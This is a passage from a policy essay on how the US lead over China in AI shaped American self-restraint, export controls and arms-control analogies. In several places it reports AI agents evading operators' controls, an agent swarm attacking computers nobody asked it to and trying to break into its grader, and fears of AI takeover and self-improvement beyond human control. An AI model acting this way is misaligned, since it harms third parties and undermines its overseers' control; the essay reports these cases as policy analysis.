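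Most of the plan's domestic recommendations would remove rules. The White House told its budget office to help agencies find and repeal regulations that slow AI, and called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. The plan accepted that states had a right to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, but in December 2025 Trump took a harder line and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

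The firmest requirement the plan proposed for Americans concerned biology. Laboratories order DNA from manufacturers, and AI may make it easier to design a dangerous sequence. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and verify who is buying. It wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." The requirement would cover universities and research institutes that receive federal research funding, but not private laboratories that take no federal money or AI developers that train models able to design such a sequence.

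CAISI would test American developers' models with the developers' consent. The White House argued that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models show what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, the purpose of examining American models closely is to prepare for foreign ones. The government would also buy only models that their developers kept free of ideological bias, which would restrict what a model tells its users but not how capable it may become.

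Some of this work has continued. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. They include notifying the government and confirming that the agents are contained before restarting them. NIST presented the practices as progress on the plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but developers are not required to follow them.

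CAISI also worked with the company Scale AI on a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models answered about half the questions correctly and the best about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a dangerous use. A regulator could use results like these, but CAISI is not a regulator and has few resources. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in August 2026 members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain models, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

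### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

The Biden administration also wanted the United States to lead in AI. On October 24, 2024, three months before he left office, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He made it policy to "preserve and expand" American advantages and warned that competitors might soon spend sums that US developers could not match without government help. He told agencies to speed up permits for data centers, protect AI companies from espionage and help foreign experts move to the United States. The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge* described the memorandum as an effort to maintain any advantage over China and other nations.

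Much of this could have appeared in Trump's plan. The testing provisions are also similar. Biden asked the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, to test at least two frontier models before release, but only if their developers cooperated, and Trump's officials kept both the institute and the voluntary tests.

Biden's policy differed in the duties it attached to the pursuit of a lead. At the time, developers still had to report large training runs under Executive Order 14110, and the memorandum added duties for the government. Every agency that used AI in national security systems had to appoint a chief AI officer, keep an annual inventory of its high-impact uses and test those uses for risk. Agencies could obtain waivers.

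A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), divided government uses of AI into prohibited ones, high-impact ones and those that affect federal employees. It barred uses that would violate constitutional rights and, as Stars and Stripes (2024) reported, any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. Biden also told the State Department to write a strategy for international AI norms, including guidance on dealing with competitors. He wanted success measured by American leadership on those norms as well as by superior technology.

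The Biden and Trump administrations both tried to keep China from getting the best chips, and they used several of the same tools. Only the Biden administration also placed a compulsory duty on developers and set detailed limits on the government's own use of AI.

Trump left the memorandum in force when he revoked Executive Order 14110. In June 2026, he replaced it and its associated guidance with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's text outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates." The new memorandum promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

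Trump kept some limits on government use. He required testing of AI systems, an updated directive on autonomous weapons and a new policy on AI in national security systems. He also banned "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, though most of that was already illegal. The public text contains no equivalent of the ban on automating nuclear weapons, but a classified annex may have one.

Other limits in the memorandum apply to the government's suppliers. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier that year is the obvious background. These terms bind American developers, but their purpose is to keep companies from restricting what the government does with AI.

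### Testing the lead as an explanation

A common explanation of American policy is that a leading state has every reason to limit its rivals but no reason to limit itself. The change of government in January 2025 lets us test this. If the lead alone determined how much the United States restrained itself, its self-restraint should have stayed about the same while its lead did. June 2026 allows a second comparison, under one president.

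| | December 2024 | February 2025 | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| Estimated Chinese lag | About seven months | About seven months | About six to eight months |
| Fastest Nvidia AI chip open to Chinese buyers | H20, without a license | H20, without a license | H200, with a license |
| Federal AI duties on US developers | Reports on large training runs | None | License requirement for two Anthropic models |
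| Rules for national security agencies' use of AI | Biden's memorandum | Biden's memorandum | Trump's replacement |

Epoch AI's estimate that the US leads China by seven months is an average, so it cannot show small monthly changes. But no estimate suggests that the lead changed nearly as much as policy did in January 2025, when the president revoked the reporting duty in a single day. Seventeen months later, with China still about as far behind, he stopped an American company from offering two models.

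The US lead alone cannot explain these changes. It may explain what stayed the same, since both presidents wanted to remain ahead and both restricted China. The United States was ahead in every column of the table, so neither the table nor more American examples can show how Washington would behave if it were behind.

The Biden and Trump administrations drew opposite conclusions from the US lead in AI. Biden's memorandum described leadership as giving the United States and like-minded countries the means to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents together. Trump's officials have reversed the usual explanation by treating the lead as a result of not regulating. The White House's June 2026 executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by claiming that the United States leads partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation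 with overly burdensome regulation." This claim is hard to reconcile with 2023 and 2024, when American developers were ahead and the reporting duty was in force for more than a year. But that duty was so mild that it would have had little effect on the lead either way.

### Light duties, DeepSeek and industry

Biden's mild requirements also provide the best reply to the test. If he asked for little and Trump asked for nothing, the change in January 2025 was small. It may matter more that neither president capped the compute developers could use or required a license for training. A lead over rivals might explain why both stayed well short of such limits, and the choice of president may have decided only whether companies filed reports.

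This is persuasive about training but less so about releases. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic affected a developer more harshly than anything Biden had ordered, despite the American lead. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the administration's change of approach that month to evidence of AI models evading their safeguards, the Anthropic dispute and the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws. Klare overstates the caution in the directives, because the review of new models is voluntary and the memorandum mostly speeds up military use. But the explanation fits the events, since the capabilities of American models had changed far more than their lead over China's.

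Another possible explanation is that fear of China grew. On January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step and performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, and Trump described R1 as a wake-up call. If Americans believed their lead was shrinking, they had a new reason to drop anything that might slow them down.

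DeepSeek cannot have caused the revocation, because the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform, and Trump issued both of his January orders before the market reacted to DeepSeek. It may well have affected what followed, including the urgency of the Action Plan and the April ban on the H20. It does not explain the later decisions on chips, since a government that feared a shrinking lead would hardly have offered China the much faster H200.

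Pressure from industry explains that offer better. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China and, after losing billions of dollars in sales, got permission to do so. Investors wanted fewer rules at home. The prominent venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz cited Biden's AI policy as one reason for backing Trump in 2024. In statements collected by the American Presidency Project, business leaders welcomed the Action Plan, including Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, who praised it for removing roadblocks. Commercial interests explain both the end of the reporting duty and the looser chip rules, while a government concerned only with keeping its lead would have had no reason to loosen them.

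Companies did not all want the same things, however. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and more government testing in its March 2025 submission for the plan, and OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. Industry also did not always get its way, as the H20 ban and the November 2026 rule on remote access show.

Neither the American lead nor the companies' interests were new in January 2025, since companies had also lobbied Biden. But companies gained better access to the people who made policy. Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the president's AI adviser and one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan. His influence seems to have continued after he left government. In May 2026 Trump dropped the stricter first draft of his order on frontier models hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence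 Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The White House had already invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

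## What kinds of limits should a leading state prefer, in theory?

US policy toward American AI developers changed twice between 2024 and 2026, while the lead over China stayed about the same, so a theory that leading states limit only their rivals is too simple. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of a race to advanced AI, and political scientists have studied how earlier leading states used their power. These scholars disagree about whether being ahead makes a state more willing to limit itself and about how a rival will respond.

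### A race between unequal teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Three numbers describe each team:

- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI. Chance fixes it before the race starts.
- Safety, s, is how much care the team takes, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Each team chooses its own level. Care slows a team down, so its score in the race is c − s, and the highest score wins.
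- Enmity, e, is how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1.

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

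Suppose that every team knows the others' capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays back as long as

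s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team gains by changing only its own choice.

| Gap Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
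| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

With the smallest gap, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would lose, because the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.2 before the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8. Once the gap is larger than the enmity, the leader is completely safe, and a bigger lead adds no more safety.

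The leader in this model restrains itself out of self-interest, because a disaster would harm it too. A wide lead lets it take precautions with less risk of losing the race. This is an argument for holding a rival back, but it depends on enmity staying the same. Armstrong and colleagues give every team one fixed level of enmity, which nothing the teams do can change. An export control is meant to increase the gap (Δ), but it may also increase enmity (e). From the second row of the table to the last, both double, and the leader is exactly as unsafe as before. A control helps only if it increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on such a scale, but it is unlikely to be fixed. China, for example, answered the affiliates rule of 2025 with controls on rare earths.

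The model also treats each team as one decision-maker, which matters for American policy. Δ is the gap between the leader and whichever team comes second. If the teams are countries, the second is China. If they are companies, it is another American company, since two American companies dominate progress at the frontier, as the blogger Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Chip controls on China do not widen the gap between American companies, so a company that fears its American competitor has the same reason to cut corners whether China is seven months or seven years behind.

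Knowing the size of the gap can also raise the risk of disaster. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The chance rises to about 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities, because close competitors then know that they are close. Governments that publish estimates of the lead in months may therefore add to the pressure they want to measure, at least when the estimates are small.

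### Buying time with export controls

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known practical version of this argument. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that two evenly matched powers would both rationally keep pushing ahead. If the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. He said it could gain such a lead by speeding up at home or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves developers less time to be careful, whereas export controls widen the gap without taking away any of that time. He added that the plan might be futile.

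Amodei accepted the usual argument against American regulation, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He wanted export controls because they would weaken that argument. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that DeepSeek's success had made the controls more important, and he kept to this view as Chinese models improved. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his January 2026 argument that there was no reason to give China's industry "a giant boost" in the few years when he expected the most powerful systems to arrive. His company, Anthropic, has also set out two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead and one in which China competes near the frontier, and it included tighter controls on compute among the steps toward the first.

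Until the autumn of 2026, the argument was mostly about gaining time. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called on American developers to start using that time. Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. Since the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

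His plan has three steps:

- Developers give outside evaluators permanent access, like that of employees, so that somebody independent can check whether they keep their safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. An extra year or two spent on making models reliably do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the danger.

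The plan still includes restraint on rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let Beijing overtake, and supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation. In a follow-up at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again combined talks with China and "holding the line on export controls." He called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human control.

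### Is the lead long enough?

This argument is harder to make now that the US lead appears shorter. In 2025, Amodei gave the example of spending a quarter of a two-year lead. China's estimated lag is now roughly seven months, and a quarter of that is less than two months. The "extra year or two" that Amodei now hopes for is longer than the whole estimated lead.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI progress, argues that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small. He thinks the American lead is nowhere near that long, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail.

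Both calculations treat the lead as a stock of months that runs down by one each month, which assumes that China advances at the same speed whatever American companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China's speed depends on theirs, and compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the answers of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and buy or rent American chips. The paper estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow in this way. On these estimates, if American companies kept each new model from the public for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American compute would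 shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this intuition into an equation. He measures capability on a scale where 0 is an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The last term is diffusion, the knowledge that leaks from the leader. Gan sets δ at about 0.106 and the starting gap at about 0.058, so diffusion brings the follower 0.0062 a month, while its own research adds only 0.0014. About four-fifths of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gains less from diffusion each month because there is less left to copy, so a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

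However, Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario and fitted δ to match them, so the share of progress due to diffusion depends on those guesses. He presents the numbers as an illustration. The model is more useful for showing how the follower's resources affect the catch-up time. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of twelve. In this model, chip controls give a leader much of the time it can pause before being caught, and so does anything that reduces diffusion.

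Gan also finds that self-restraint can backfire. Some domestic rules, such as a ceiling on the risk a company may run each month, slow development most near the end, when systems are most dangerous. They make the leader's own program safer, but a follower that is still racing can then catch up at a high level of capability, which raises the total risk to the world. A leading state that acts alone should therefore prefer limits that spread the delay over the whole period to ones that concentrate it near the end.

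### Who would spend the lead?

A lead gives a state the option of going more slowly, but critics of the buy-time argument think states usually use a lead to go faster.

Several companies share the American lead, and each would lose customers and investors if it slowed down alone. According to Fudan University, Anthropic conceded in an earlier proposal for a coordinated pause that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less, because its competitors would pass it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the call to slow down came from the company then winning the race, while it prepared to sell shares to the public. That does not make Amodei insincere, but the leading company gains if every company keeps its place.

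Amodei concedes part of the objection. His strategy is for Anthropic to lead so that other companies copy its safety practices, but in November he wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field." In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that a company that races to lead on safety induces others to race too, and that it could set a good example from second place. States face the same problem, because China has more reason to speed up when the United States moves faster to have time in reserve.

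Washington's record supports the critics more than Amodei. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a policy of helping American companies reach the most powerful systems while slowing China down. During the years of chip controls, Washington imposed only one general duty on developers, the short-lived reporting requirement, and the AI Action Plan included no plan for giving up any of the US lead.

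The buy-time argument is right about what a lead makes possible, but it leaves out a step. Export controls can give American companies extra months, but only a rule that binds all of them at once can make them use those months for safety. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that American companies, unlike the American and Chinese governments, can all be brought under one law. Congress has not passed such a law, and companies that agreed among themselves to go slower would risk antitrust suits. A government that tightens export controls without passing the domestic law gets the drawbacks of the strategy, including any increase in hostility, and few of the safety benefits.

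### What a rival does when it is behind

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the runner-up either cuts corners on safety or gives up. Other writers allow the runner-up to sabotage the leader or make a deal with it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to achieving lasting dominance through AI would frighten its rivals into stopping it, with cyberattacks on its training runs or, in the extreme, with strikes on its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also propose that states keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and that the United States build more of its own chips.

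If they are right, a leading state has a reason to restrain itself apart from the risk of accidents, because it must avoid looking as if it is about to win for good. A larger lead would then make the state less safe, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found. The argument depends on rivals being able to detect a dangerous project in time. Rivals can see chips and buildings but not what a data center is computing, so they might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

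Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They start from the belief that usually drives calls for a race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain decisive military power. If that is true, they argue, a rival about to lose would have good reason to attack first, the racers would have no time to ensure they could control their systems, and even a victory would put dangerous power in the hands of a few people at home. They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to stop if it were confident the other had stopped too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On this view, a leading state should want verified mutual limits because it lacks confidence that its rival would stop.

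Which of these situations applies depends on how much each side fears losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe causes a loss of C, which can be larger than 1.

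In a simplified case, the leader has paused and the laggard is sure it would win by racing. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C to the laggard, and pausing is worth 1 − W, since the leader then wins safely. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the laggard stops racing only when C is above about 5.7, meaning it thinks a catastrophe is nearly six times as bad as victory is good. If W is 0.7, the threshold falls to about 3.7. A leader so far ahead that it would win even while pausing gets 1 by pausing and at most 0.85 by racing, so it pauses whatever C is.

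The full model, which also includes uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, has four outcomes:

- Both states pause, because each fears a catastrophe more than it values winning.
- Both race, typically when they are nearly level and fear each other more than an accident.
- Both would prefer to pause but neither trusts the other, as Katzke and Futerman describe.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a chance to overtake and fears a catastrophe less. The paper's name for this outcome is Subversion.

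Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not passed peer review. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. But the model's structure is useful without the numbers because it separates the leader's reasons from the laggard's.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses the model to criticize Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The column argues that Amodei assumes China will keep racing while the United States slows, and that he wants to use export controls to remove China's chance to overtake. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and the column complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on incidents with Beijing. This criticism goes a little too far, because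 the laggard races when it sees a chance to overtake, and a control that completely removed that chance might also stop it. But the actual controls are too leaky to do that, so evidence of danger is the more promising way to change Beijing's mind. The column's point about W is stronger. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins," and in the model, a leader and a laggard who both believe this have the least room for any agreement.

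*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will refuse any agreement on pace that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal. If so, the limit a leading state would most like to propose, a freeze at current levels, is the one its rival has most reason to reject.

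### Binding oneself and inhibiting others

Political scientists have studied the same choices for longer, mostly without equations. G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines what states do when a major war leaves them far ahead of everyone else. They can dominate the others, withdraw, or build a lasting order. Ikenberry argues that a leading state can build such an order by joining institutions that limit how it can use its power. Weaker states then fear it less and accept its position, so it needs fewer resources to enforce its will, and the rules may keep serving its interests after its advantage fades. He expects this to work best when the leader is far ahead and the states involved are democracies, because their open politics makes their promises easier to trust.

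Ikenberry's argument implies that the United States should have welcomed the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue, which would have placed no burden on American developers and made the US lead easier for other countries to accept. The US vote against the panel in February 2026 therefore counts against his theory as a description of current American policy, though the Biden administration's behavior fits it better.

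A leader that follows Ikenberry's logic must also expect its advantage to fade. It binds others to good rules now so that those rules still serve it after its lead has gone, and a president who thinks that whoever wins AI wins for good has no reason to do this. Trump's officials have instead tried to make American leadership attractive by offering chips, models and finance. But a supplier can withdraw goods more easily than a state can leave an institution, and the H20 ban and its reversal three months later gave buyers a reason to worry. Ikenberry's theory also deals more with a leader's followers than with its main adversary, so it could be right about Japan or France and explain little about China.

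The historian Francis Gavin studied a policy that looks much more like chip controls. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), he argues that a central aim of US foreign policy since 1945 has been to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, alongside containing the Soviet Union and keeping world trade open. The United States pursued this aim against friends as well as enemies, with treaties, security guarantees, export controls, sanctions and sometimes threats of force. Nuclear weapons let a weak state deter a strong one, so each new nuclear power reduced what the United States could do with its other military advantages.

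Inhibition explains several things that Ikenberry's theory doesn't. The AI Diffusion Rule put quotas on dozens of friendly countries, and the Action Plan threatened allies that sold China what American companies were barred from selling. A leading state that fears the spread of a technology will restrain its partners too. Gavin's account also predicts cooperation between rivals, since two leading powers can share an interest in keeping a weapon from everybody else. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses this reasoning in its discussion of rogue actors. The New Indian Express finds four levels of agreement with China in Amodei's essay. The least demanding, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, would also require neither side to give up anything it wants.

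The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because chips are a commercial product. No American company made its living by selling warheads abroad, and no lobby asked presidents to allow it, but commercial interest in chip sales helped to loosen the controls in January 2026. Inhibition will be less steady for a product that companies sell than for a weapon that only governments own.

### The price of being inspected

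Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) offers an explanation, which Ikenberry and Gavin do not, for why states that would both gain from a limit so often fail to agree on one. An agreement needs enough inspection for each side to see that the other complies, but inspection also reveals other things, such as where weapons are and how to destroy them. If assuring one side requires more inspection than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both want the limit.

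Both halves of this problem look serious in AI. Assurance requires a lot of inspection, because a data center training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Inspectors who got close enough to tell the difference might learn how the models work. This danger is greater for the leader, whose methods are more worth copying. In Gan's illustration, the follower already gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader, and an inspection agreement could give it another way to learn from the leader.

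That makes some kinds of limit much easier to agree on than others. Satellites and customs records can help count chips and large buildings. Nobody outside a company can measure how fast its AI is improving itself, which is a problem for Amodei's proposed speed limit. The embedded evaluators in his plan avoid the secrecy problem at home, because a trusted American organization such as the testing group METR sees inside the company and competitors do not. In an agreement between the US and China, each government would have to trust the other country's evaluators.

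A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time if both states stop improving their models but keep installing chips. Gan calculates that a state that cheated would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, because it would have more compute every month. In his example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later, so the other side has less time to react and must pay for closer monitoring. After about 19 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and deterring cheaters then costs more than cooperation is worth. The agreement could last about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the two states could never have agreed if it cost twice as much.

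These figures depend on invented payoffs, and Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring. His model leaves out the risk, described by Coe and Vaynman, that monitoring gives away secrets, which would shorten the period further. By comparison, Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreed pause, is meant to last five years. Even so, Gan's result implies that a pause undermines itself if it leaves chip production alone, so a lasting agreement would probably need to limit new compute too.

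### Five predictions

Put together, these arguments support five predictions about a leading state. Each could turn out to be false.

1. A leading state accepts limits that cost it little or that mainly keep third parties out, and refuses limits that would let its closest rival catch up. Gavin's account and the race models both point this way. A leading state that accepted a binding cap on its own most advanced systems, at a level its rival had not yet reached and without a comparable concession, would refute the prediction.

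2. It turns to serious self-restraint when it becomes afraid of its own technology, and a growing lead alone does not bring this about. Armstrong and colleagues would expect a wider lead to be enough, so the two claims can be tested against each other. Strict and lasting limits on domestic developers, adopted as the lead widened and without new evidence of danger, would refute the prediction. So would a grave accident with the leader's own systems that led to no new binding rule.

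3. It prefers voluntary commitments and checks by its own institutions to foreign inspection, and accepts foreign inspection only where inspectors can count things without learning how they work. This follows from Coe and Vaynman. An agreement that let a rival's inspectors examine training runs inside the leader's laboratories would refute it.

4. It negotiates limits on itself in small groups, usually with its main rival alone, and uses universal forums for limits that fall mostly on others. Fewer parties make cheating easier to notice, and a small group gives weaker states no vote on the leader's conduct. Ikenberry's theory suggests a broader choice of forum. A leading state that put its own developers under binding rules made by a body such as the United Nations, before it had any comparable agreement with its main rival, would refute the prediction.

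5. A rival under restraint builds substitutes and retaliates where it can, and it refuses binding limits on its own progress until it has either narrowed the gap or won relief from the restraint. The prediction combines Salib and Goldstein's premise with the possibility that controls raise enmity. It would be false if China accepted an inspected cap on training its largest models while American chip controls stayed as strict as they became in November 2026 and Washington offered nothing in exchange.

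## How did earlier leading states treat limits on themselves?

Arms control offers older evidence on these predictions. Between 1921 and 1972 the United States decided five times whether to limit a weapon in which it led or could soon have led. It accepted limits on battleships, above-ground nuclear tests and germ weapons. It offered to give up its atomic bombs, but on terms the Soviet Union rejected. In 1972 it agreed to freeze the number of its long-range missiles but left itself free to put more warheads on each one.

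### Battleships, 1922

At the end of the First World War, Britain had the largest navy in the world, but the United States had the money and the shipyards to overtake it. Japan, the main American rival in the Pacific, came third. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, when talks opened in Washington in November 1921, Japan's strength in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) was 55 percent of America's, and its economic output was 18 percent of America's. The Japanese delegation's chief naval aide represented officers who believed that American industry could outbuild Japan indefinitely.

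Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Naval Conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan scrapped ships too. The treaty of February 1922 (text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) capped each country's long-term capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Governments had to sink their surplus ships, break them up or turn them into targets.

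Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States gave up the chance to build a fleet larger than anyone else's. The treaty let Britain keep 580,450 tons of existing ships against 500,650 for the United States, with the two fleets to draw level as old ships retired. How much the United States gave up depends on whether Congress would have paid for a larger fleet, which it had become reluctant to do. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls the naval race financially unsustainable and lists what the United States gained: parity with Britain, an end to the alliance between Britain and Japan, and a fixed margin of 10 to 6 over the Japanese navy. American codebreakers helped by reading Tokyo's telegrams, from which they knew that Japan would settle for 6 although its delegates were asking for 7.

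Japan had its own reasons to accept a smaller fleet. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw that a limit on Japan's fleet would also shrink the American one. Japan also won a ban on new bases and fortifications on most Pacific islands, including the American-held Philippines and Guam. According to Naval Gazing (2018), bargaining over individual ships let Japan keep its newest battleship, *Mutsu*, the Americans finish two nearly complete ones, and the British build two new ones.

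The treaty provided for no inspectors, and they were hardly necessary. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch, and governments had to tell each other when they laid down a replacement and how large it was. The treaty worked for battleships, but the signatories soon competed in cruisers instead. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, so navies built many at or just over the cap. A second treaty in 1930 limited cruisers too. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that this treaty also extended the halt on replacing battleships through 1936.

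By then Japan wanted equality, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The preamble of the 1936 agreement, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, names only the United States, France and the British Empire. In 1937 Japan began building *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the old limit. The ratio had held for about 14 years, but Japan, which had the smaller share, left when it thought it could do better alone. That supports the claim that a rival will resist an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

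### Atomic bombs, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had an estimated 11, according to CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. American officials disagreed about how long this monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime science, wrote in 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave a range of four to twenty years in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*. In early 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought that a great power would need five to seven years to build a bomb with help from the most advanced industrial countries, and fifteen to twenty without it.

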